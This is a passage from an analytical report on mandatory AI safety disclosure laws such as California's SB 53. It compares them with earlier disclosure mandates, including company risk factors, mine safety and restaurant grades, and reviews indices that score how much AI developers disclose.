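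Fear of lawsuits can also make documents longer. Grossman considers a duty to disclose every material fact, as in American securities law. A buyer who later suffers a loss can sue over an omission and search the seller's records for evidence. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers can no longer pick out what reveals quality. Grossman concludes that people are better off without such a duty when disclosure is costless, but urges "extreme caution" about extending this conclusion to costly disclosure. The danger seems smaller under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

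The length of a disclosure is ambiguous evidence of how informative it is. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must disclose a piece of news but chooses how informative and how complex to make the disclosure. Only sophisticated investors understand the complex version. Complexity can convey more precise information or hide it, and a 200-page system card could do either, depending on who reads it.

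None of these models includes lawyers, whose incentives probably favour boilerplate. Once a document has legal force, a company's lawyers have a reason to check every sentence. They may be blamed for a false claim but are unlikely to get much credit for an informative one. The safest wording is often the statute's own, since a prosecutor would find it hard to object to.

A legal minimum can also become the norm. A developer that discloses nothing invites suspicion, but one that files only the required report looks compliant. *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) describes this effect in standard models. Mandatory information leaves investors less uncertain, so they judge a firm less harshly for volunteering nothing more, and the firm volunteers less.

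Their model also allows the opposite result. When investors have good private information, a strong firm can stay silent and still get some credit. Mandatory disclosure leads investors to rely less on that information, which gives the firm more reason to speak. This effect can outweigh the opposing one when disclosure is costly and investors' private information is precise. It works through share prices, so it applies only loosely to safety disclosures. However, outside researchers who test models themselves are in a somewhat similar position to these investors.

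Mandates also weaken disclosure as a signal of quality. In the original example, readers could infer that a developer was at 60 or above just from the fact that it had published a safety document. Under a mandate, every developer publishes one. If the documents are vague, readers learn less from reading them than they used to learn from knowing who had published.

Finally, a company can avoid having anything to disclose. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Matthews and Postlewaite that sellers may choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can demand it later. The EU's AI Act limits this option by requiring developers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models.

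### How a duty can make disclosures more informative

A mandate can make companies easier to compare. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can absorb only some of a salesman's facts, the salesman will report the most favourable ones. A developer that has run many tests can do the same in a system card. A law that specifies which results every developer must report removes that choice. SB 53 specifies which subjects developers must cover but not which tests, so it provides only part of this benefit.

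Mandates can also help readers who don't know what to ask. Grossman accepts that disclosure laws appear useful when a product could have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know which ones to ask about. Most people wouldn't think to ask how a company manages the risks of using its own models internally, so they would conclude nothing from its silence. SB 53 requires every large developer to address that question.

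A legal duty may protect companies that already publish from being undercut by silent rivals. Without the duty, the developer at 60 ends up with 45 points and the two silent developers with 30 each. The duty leaves the first developer at 45 but lowers the other two to 25 and 5. A company that cares about its position relative to competitors may then be willing to publish more.

Ding's model suggests that when disclosure is voluntary, rivals discount a warning as evidence of progress because they know that advanced laboratories often keep quiet. If every laboratory had to publish its dangerous findings, each report would be stronger evidence that its author was ahead. A mandate could therefore spread the burden of disclosure more evenly but make competitors react more strongly to each report.

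Penalties for false statements are perhaps the most important mechanism in a mandate's favour. The unraveling argument works without a duty to disclose, but only if something stops companies from lying. If the developer at 20 could claim to be at 100 without penalty, readers would have to discount every developer's claims. SB 53's ban on misleading statements makes honest claims more believable.

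That same ban creates some of the liability that could push developers towards boilerplate. The strength of that push depends largely on how the ban treats honest mistakes. SB 53's good-faith exception should make precision less risky, but a cautious company may not want to be the first to test what it covers.

### What each mechanism predicts

- Disclosure costs: most of the new information should come from developers that had published least, with little change among the early publishers.
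- Liability for precise statements: numerical thresholds, deadlines and firm promises should disappear from frameworks, while test results in system cards survive better.
- Drafting by lawyers: documents should repeat the statute's phrases, and a compliance framework should be vaguer than the voluntary one beside it.
- A legal minimum that becomes the norm: developers should drop material that the law does not require.
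- Loss of the signal: careful developers should look for other ways to stand out, such as commissioning outside audits.
- Comparability: several companies should report the same measurements, including unflattering ones.
- Protection from silent rivals: leading developers should release information they had held back, once competitors face the same duty.
- Penalties for falsehood: unsupported claims of safety should disappear or gain evidence, and companies should publish more corrections.

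## What earlier disclosure mandates did to company reports

Older disclosure laws give some idea of which predictions are likely to come true. The best-studied is a rule on American companies' annual reports. Under it, the companies that had disclosed least began to disclose more, but much of what they added was generic. A rule that required mine owners to report the number of safety violations had a clearer effect.

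### How researchers measure boilerplate

Researchers who study thousands of reports can't read them all, so they count features of the text. Take two invented sentences about cyber risk, each 20 words long:

- Sentence A: "We may experience cyberattacks that could have a material adverse effect on our business, financial condition and results of operations."
- Sentence B: "In March 2026, thieves stole records of 40,000 customers from our Dublin office, and the response cost us $3 million."

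One measure, from *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), counts a sentence as boilerplate if it contains a four-word phrase that at least 75 percent of companies used that year. Sentence B almost certainly wouldn't count, but Sentence A probably would, because "a material adverse effect" is a stock phrase in American company reports.

Another measure counts specific names and figures. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used software to count mentions of people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divided the total by the number of words. Sentence A has none, and Sentence B has three (March 2026, Dublin and $3 million), or 150 per 1,000 words. The software does not count plain numbers, so it misses the 40,000 customers, arguably the most useful figure in the sentence.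 When accounting students rated 94 risk sections for specificity, their ratings correlated moderately with the software's (0.51).

The remaining measure compares a text with the previous year's version. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) splits each text into overlapping three-word phrases and divides the number of phrases that appear in both years by the number that appear in either. If the company repeats sentence A unchanged the next year, the sentence scores 1. If it repeats sentence B but raises the cost to $5 million, 16 of the original 18 phrases remain and two new ones appear, so the score is 16/20, or 0.8. The new figure barely affects the score, even though it may be important to investors.

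| Measure | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a phrase most companies use | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Specific terms per 1,000 words | 0 | 150 |
| Similarity to next year's version | 1.0 | 0.8 |

None of these measures tests whether a sentence is true or important, so a company could raise its specificity score by adding irrelevant details, such as the name of its head office.

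### Risk factors in American annual reports

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2005, most have had to include a section on the main risks to their business. The SEC told companies to avoid boilerplate but did not specify which risks to cover.

Many companies described their risks voluntarily before the mandate. A 1995 law protects companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as the forecasts come with "meaningful cautionary statements". The mandate therefore applied both to companies that already published their risks and to companies that had published little, as with AI safety frameworks.

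Nelson and Pritchard followed two groups of companies from 1996 to 2010: 181 with a high risk of shareholder lawsuits, which had good reason to publish warnings voluntarily, and 112 with a low risk. In the high-risk group, the median length of the risk section grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. In the low-risk group, the median never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. It jumped in 2005 but usually stayed below half the high-risk group's median.

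The low-risk companies' text also became easier to read. Its similarity to the previous year's text fell sharply in 2005, when these companies had to write new sections, but soon returned to its earlier level. Both groups copied heavily from their own previous reports, with a median similarity score of about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. The average score between two different companies was 0.02.

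Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether these sections helped predict how risky a company's shares would be over the following year. Under voluntary disclosure, the high-risk group's sections were significantly more informative than the low-risk group's. After 2005, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the mandate led reluctant companies to publish more meaningful warnings. That is plausible, but the early disclosers' text also became somewhat harder to read after the mandate, so the gap could have narrowed partly because their sections became less informative.

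Dyer and colleagues reached a less favourable view from a much larger sample of 75,991 annual reports by 10,452 companies. Between 1996 and 2013, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, and the amount of boilerplate roughly tripled. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics, three of which accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls (the checks a company runs on its own accounting) and fair value (estimates of what assets would sell for today).

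New rules probably caused most of this growth. Text on each topic increased sharply when the relevant rule took effect. Dyer and colleagues also examined 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the US, which did not have to follow the American rules on risk factors and internal controls. Those reports contained almost nothing on either topic, and the amount did not increase.

The table gives the researchers' median figures for each kind of text. "Other text" excludes everything companies wrote mainly to comply with accounting and disclosure standards.

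| Kind of text | Boilerplate | Repeats last year's phrases | Specific terms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 |
| Fair value | 36% | 84% | 19 |
| Other text | 23% | 65% | 54 |

Risk factors look only slightly worse than other text when measured by shared phrases, but they contain about a quarter as many specific terms. A study that used only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion. The figure for internal controls is high because the rule is fairly precise about what companies must state, so they all write much the same thing.

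Companies with the least risk to report wrote the most generic risk sections. Dyer and colleagues compared companies with the most and least volatile share prices and found that those with the least volatile prices expanded their risk sections substantially after 2005. Those sections had more boilerplate, more repetition and fewer numbers. In fair-value disclosures, by contrast, companies with many intangible assets, for which the rule was most relevant, added more than twice as much text as those with few, and the quality of the text did not differ consistently between the two groups. Dyer and colleagues suggest that companies had more freedom to tailor fair-value disclosures to what was material.

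These findings are compatible with Nelson and Pritchard's, because a company that had published two vague paragraphs could improve on its own record and still be vaguer than its peers. The two studies also define low risk differently, one by the chance of a lawsuit and the other by share-price volatility. In *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in the larger study, since it is such a broad overview. Dyer and colleagues note that they did not test whether the text informed anyone.

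### Whether investors learned anything

Research by Campbell and colleagues (2014), which Hope and colleagues review, suggests that the risk sections were not pure boilerplate, at least in their first years. Companies with more debt wrote more about debt risks, and companies with more volatile shares wrote more about company-specific risks. The number of risk-related words also helped predict the later volatility of a company's shares, even after accounting for past volatility.

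Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 and found that share prices moved more in the three days around publication when the risk section was more specific. The effect was small. A typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) added 0.08 percentage points to the price movement, which averaged about 4 percent. Sums of money and dates contributed the most. As a check, the researchers compared the wording from 2006 with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the mandate, and found no relationship, which makes it less likely that some permanent feature of the companies explains the result.

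They also found that companies with higher research spending wrote less specific risk sections, presumably to avoid helping competitors. Specific wording had a significant effect only among companies that reported no research spending. This is discouraging for AI safety disclosure, since frontier developers spend heavily on research and compete closely.

The benefits may also have faded. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that share, option and bond markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures in 2006–2008 but much less in 2009–2014. The disclosures also became less closely related to companies' later risk of bankruptcy. The decline occurred because newly added risks had become less informative, not because companies kept repeating old text.

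This finding can be partly reconciled with the more favourable studies. Campbell and colleagues used data from the early years, when Beatty and colleagues also found market reactions. Hope and colleagues compared specific sections with vague ones, and specific sections could remain more useful even as the average section became less useful. The financial crisis also complicates the comparison, because investors may have paid unusual attention to risk just before and during it. Still, a study that stopped three years after the mandate would have given too favourable a picture, and the AI disclosure laws are much less than three years old.

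The evidence on changes to risk sections is more encouraging. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* reports that investors were less uncertain about a company's risk when the company had made larger changes to its individual risk factors. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* reports that companies that updated their risk factors during the year had lower share returns around the time of the update than companies that did not. But investors may not notice changes quickly. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) describes work by economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago, who found that changes to the text of annual reports had little immediate effect on share prices but strongly predicted later price changes.

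### Why the boilerplate lasted

The SEC has criticised generic risk factors for years, but companies still write them. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found a reason in how judges and officials treat them. The paper examined more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 on whether to dismiss lawsuits over company forecasts. Judges were less likely to find warnings inadequate when the warnings were longer and less specific. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola partly by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages.

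SEC staff were also less likely to send a critical letter about risk factors when the wording closely resembled that of other companies in the industry. Cazier and colleagues suggest that reviewers use those companies as a benchmark. A director at a large accounting firm told them that the firm keeps a database of past disclosures and SEC comments to help clients draft their own disclosures. Another study, quoted in Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, found that companies copied risk factors in a "follow the leader" pattern and were then slow to revise them when the facts changed.

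Official advice to be specific had little effect because companies that ignored it fared better in court. California's Attorney General could create the same incentive to be vague under SB 53 by accepting any framework that resembles those of the developer's competitors.

Researchers disagree about how the risk of lawsuits affects the readability of company reports. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies at higher risk of being sued wrote more readable warnings. But *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of lawsuits makes financial reports harder to read. Its evidence includes companies that wrote more readable reports as they worried less about whether their warnings were adequate. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns risk sections and the second concerns whole reports.

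Boilerplate may even lead companies to disclose more elsewhere. HKUST's research summary *How Cautionary Language Help Companies Avoid Lawsuits and Encourage Information* (2022) reports that some companies responded to the mandate with long, seemingly boilerplate warnings and then published more forecasts, because the warnings protected them from lawsuits. Investors gained information from the forecasts rather than from the section that the rule had created. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for forecasts beyond its good-faith exception.

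### Mines and supply chains

Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that report to the SEC to include safety figures for each mine, such as the number of serious violations and deaths, in their financial reports. The government's mine-safety agency had already published this information online, so the law gave the public almost no new facts.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety figures in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the mines under the rule, relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that companies gave up some output per worker for safety. The researchers think investors became more aware of safety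 problems once the figures appeared in documents they already used.

This is strong evidence that where information appears can affect behaviour. It gives less support to letting companies describe their own risks, because government inspectors had recorded the violations and the companies could not replace the numbers with vague prose.

Another part of the same 2010 law requires companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, studied reports from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80 percent of the companies said they could not determine the minerals' country of origin, and only 1 percent could certify that their products were free of conflict minerals. Readers learned very little about the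 minerals, though they did learn that companies knew little about their suppliers. The policy may also have caused harm, since Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that armed groups looted civilians more often after this law and related restrictions on mining.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires even less. Companies with annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The act suggests topics but does not require them, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. An independent review for the British government estimated in 2019 that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all. The act set no fine for this, and the government could only ask a court to order a company to publish a statement.

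A similar law in California seems to have done more. Since 2012, large retailers and manufacturers there have had to disclose what they do, if anything, to check their suppliers for slavery and trafficking. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (She, 2022) found that these companies increased their checks and that their suppliers' human-rights performance improved. Like SB 53, the law lists subjects and leaves the content to the company. This result is therefore some evidence that a loosely worded mandate can change what companies do, even if their published statements are dull.

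### Restaurant grades and food labels

For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998, the county began requiring restaurants to post a grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

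*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more and better data and did not support the result on illness. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading rules.

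The higher inspection scores are less convincing on their own. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away. This is less of a problem for the mine-safety study because injuries fell along with citations.

Food labels show that disclosures can be wrong when nobody checks them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994 and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal regulators later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, although competitors can.

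### Two digital mandates

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such software to screen candidates has had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary, and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

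These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an algorithm, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be ignoring it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so publishing nothing does not make an employer look bad. Nearly all the published audits met a common rule of thumb for fairness, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most successful group's, but employers with worse results may not have published them.

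The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by having the European Commission name the companies that must comply. Each year, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society, including risks to elections and children. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish both the risk assessment and the audit report, with redactions where necessary. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The companies on the Commission's list did publish, and the first large batch of reports appeared in November 2024.

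The content of the reports was less impressive. In a 2025 analysis of the first reports, a coalition of civil society groups complained that platforms described their safeguards at length but gave outsiders little data for judging whether they worked. American risk-factor disclosures had a similar weakness. A large fine and a clear list of covered companies can get reports published, but companies can still fill them with description if the law does not specify what to measure.

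The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned narrower duties than risk assessment. X's violations included an inadequate public database of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to data. Officials can more easily test whether a database works than show that a risk assessment is too vague.

### Does mandated disclosure fail in general?

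The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure mandates usually fail. A mandate works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies provide it clearly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. They argue that each of these steps often fails. Lawmakers keep passing mandates anyway because disclosure costs the government little and few people oppose it. Each new mandate leaves people with even less time for any one document.

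Fung, Graham and Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 disclosure policies. They accept that many fail, but argue that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice the response and change their behaviour. A hygiene grade at the restaurant door is one of their best examples because customers see it just before deciding whether to eat there.

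The later evidence supports parts of both arguments. Ho and colleagues overturned the best evidence that restaurant grades improved health, which supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider. The mine-safety results support Fung and colleagues, since the same facts had more effect once they appeared in documents that investors already used. New York's hiring law failed because most employers published nothing, so it doesn't test either theory about readers.

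Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest for ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient with a consent form, and weaker for documents with specialist readers. Few people read a 10-K, but the investors who do can affect the share price, which everyone sees. Safety frameworks also have specialist readers, including researchers, journalists and regulators, so the fact that most chatbot users will never open one is not a serious objection.

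The harder problem for AI safety disclosure is that those specialists have limited ways to act on what they read. An investor who dislikes a disclosed risk can sell the shares. A researcher who finds a weak threshold in a framework can publish a criticism, but has no routine decision like that to make. Regulators can act directly, so their willingness to challenge vague documents is especially important.

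### Features of informative mandates

The case for requiring companies to report facts is fairly strong, provided the law specifies which facts to report without dictating the wording. The internal-control rule shows how standard requirements can produce nearly identical text. The case for independent checking is also good, and Bommasani and colleagues draw the same lesson from consumer products and energy. The case for letting companies skip irrelevant topics is more tentative because it rests mainly on the fair-value comparison.

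| Feature | Evidence from earlier mandates | SB 53 | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules specify facts to report | Mine owners gave counts; companies could describe risk factors as they liked | Mostly lists subjects | Requires a forecast and a justification for accepting risks |
| Someone outside the company produces or checks the facts | Inspectors recorded mine violations; food regulators stopped random tests | No audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
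| Outsiders can tell who must comply | The EU names large platforms; New York employers judge for themselves | Often hard to tell | Public list of signatories |
| Readers can act on what they learn | Investors can trade shares; few readers can act on a slavery statement | The Attorney General can sue | The AI Office can order changes |
| Companies can skip what is irrelevant | They tailored fair-value text more than risk factors | Large developers must cover all ten subjects | Some exemptions for safer models |
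| Vague wording carries a cost | Courts and SEC staff tended to favour generic risk factors | Depends on the Attorney General | Depends on the AI Office |
| Readers can find changes easily | Investors were slow to react to changes in annual reports | Justification for material changes only | Changelog for every update, sent to the AI Office |

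## What developers disclosed voluntarily, as the indices measured it

How much developers disclosed voluntarily is the baseline for judging whether the new laws improved disclosure. Several groups of researchers have scored this, and most developers did badly. The best-known average score fell sharply in 2025, just as the first disclosure duties began, but much of the fall came from changes in which companies the researchers scored and what they asked.

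### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their flagship models. A team of academics, mostly at Stanford University, published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In each edition, a developer gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 on the model itself (including its risks and safeguards), and 36 on how people use it and how the developer handles misuse.

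The Foundation Model Transparency Index team has changed how it gathers evidence. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 developers wrote their own reports, which often included information they had never published. In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports. It then compiled reports on six other important developers, with help from an AI agent that looked for material the team had missed.

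Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreements. In 2025 they initially agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Each company then sees its provisional score and can correct mistakes or disclose more. In 2025 this step raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The scoring of OpenAI's o3 model shows how strict the indicators can be. OpenAI's system card named several outside organisations that had tested the model before release, including METR and government institutes in the US and Britain. But Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 on the indicator for testing before release, which also required OpenAI to disclose any payments and the terms of the testing, such as whether it could control publication of the results. The same passage in the system card earned a point on a looser indicator about who had evaluated the model's risks.

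A score of 0 can mean that a developer wrote nothing or that it left out one important detail. A developer can also earn some points by admitting that it does nothing. If OpenAI had stated that nobody outside the company had tested o3, it would have earned the point it missed. Because the index measures disclosure, a reckless company could score well by reporting its practices candidly.

### The scores, and why the average fell

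The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The last two columns below show how many of the five risk indicators and five risk-mitigation indicators each company satisfied in 2025.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
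| Writer | 56 | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 0 | 0 |

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average score came from changes in which companies were scored. Five developers from the 2024 edition dropped out, which lowered the average by about 3 points because they had scored above average. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered it by another 8 or 9 points. The nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, and all of that decline came from Meta and Mistral. The other seven rose slightly as a group because of large gains at IBM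 and Writer.

Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret because the team changed or replaced most of the indicators. Nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Some became harder to satisfy. A developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. The team made a few others easier, for example by asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

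The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. A company can include unpublished information in its own report, but researchers can only use what is public. The companies that declined also seem more secretive in general. On six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a change log, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others.

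Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 reflects several of these changes. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model whose weights anyone could download to one whose weights are secret. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 looks more like a real reduction in disclosure, because Meta wrote its own report both times and lost points in all three parts of the index.

There is also direct evidence that some companies disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems enforced the company's rules on misuse. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for o3.

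The companies' answers became longer in 2025, and some of the extra text was boilerplate. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement, that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". But the answers that earned points became more specific and easier to compare, which the researchers attribute partly to the example answers they supplied for the first time. IBM copied the format of the examples almost every time. The more specific answers are modest evidence that a good template can improve disclosure even without a legal duty.

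The team does not appear to have published a later edition by early December 2026. It expects the next one to show more disclosure about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it.

### What developers disclosed about risk

Most of the index has little to do with severe risks, so a developer's total is a poor measure of its safety disclosures. OpenAI's total of 35 is less than half of Writer's 72. But OpenAI satisfied seven of the ten indicators on risks and mitigations, the same number as Anthropic, while Writer satisfied four.

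On average, companies satisfied 32 percent of the indicators on risks and 37 percent of those on mitigations. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published results from risk tests when they released their models. Only three showed how well their mitigations worked, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the product, while disclosing risks could expose them to lawsuits.

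Seven of the companies disclosed risk thresholds, the points at which they would add safeguards or delay a release. The laws in California and the EU now address many of the same topics, and Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing much of what these laws require. Google satisfied only three of the ten risk and mitigation indicators, Meta one and xAI none, so any improvement should be easiest to see at these three companies.

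### How much the safety frameworks committed companies to

The index includes few questions about safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of the twelve Seoul signatories that had published one. The researchers, all from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike the index, their scale gives partial credit, with seven levels from 0 to 100 percent. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

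Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, usually because it relied on undefined words such as "severe". Most companies also kept discretion over major decisions such as whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who would make them.

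Some companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. A framework that combined the best existing answer for each criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median score.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. They also scored only the commitments in the frameworks, so a company with careful internal procedures and a short framework would score poorly. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Even a high score would not show that a company's thresholds were sensible, because a company could define a threshold clearly but set it too high to prevent harm.

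Rankings also depend on which documents the researchers read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21 percent) just above Google DeepMind (20 percent) because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios in more detail and uses less discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considered other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5 percent.

### Broken pledges and late system cards

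Stelling and colleagues name six of the eight Seoul signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Companies also had a mixed record on the commitments they made at the White House. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these pledges in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that the evidence was weakest for the promise to protect model weights, on which 11 of the 16 had published nothing by the end of 2024. The 2025 transparency index found that 8 of its 13 companies described their security measures, partly because some of them disclosed this information for the index. The two studies covered different companies, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

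Several well-known models came out in 2025 without the expected documents:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish its model card until April. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay attracted scrutiny from British lawmakers.
- Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, although it had written a detailed one for Llama 2.
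- xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. Stelling and colleagues add that the model exceeded cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, which the company left out of the final version in August.

Google and Meta had promised such reports at the White House, but the pledge had no deadline or penalty. Under SB 53, a large developer now breaks the law if it publishes a model card weeks late, provided the model is above the computing threshold and the developer has not published the required information elsewhere.

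### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosures. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, arranged under 37 indicators in six areas, and graded each company from A to F in each area. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check these grades as easily as they can check the yes-or-no scores in the transparency index.

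No company scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where a C is worth 2, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Information sharing was one of the stronger areas, where Anthropic earned a B+ and no company failed. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-.

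The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. It also found that all these companies except xAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments built a durable replacement. Competition probably explains part of the retreat, since some companies made their pledges conditional on what rivals do. But the institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, so companies may also have weakened their promises because breaking them had become risky. The grades are consistent with both explanations.

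The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), is a better guide to voluntary behaviour because its evidence ends in November 2025, before California's law took effect and before the EU could impose fines. It found that companies' practices already fell short of the standard set by the EU's Code.

### What it would take to credit the law

A rise in these scores in 2026 or 2027 will not by itself show that the laws made developers disclose more than they would have without a legal duty, because several other things changed at the same time.

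System cards may have become longer and more detailed because models became more capable, rather than because of the law. By 2025, several companies reported that they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release.

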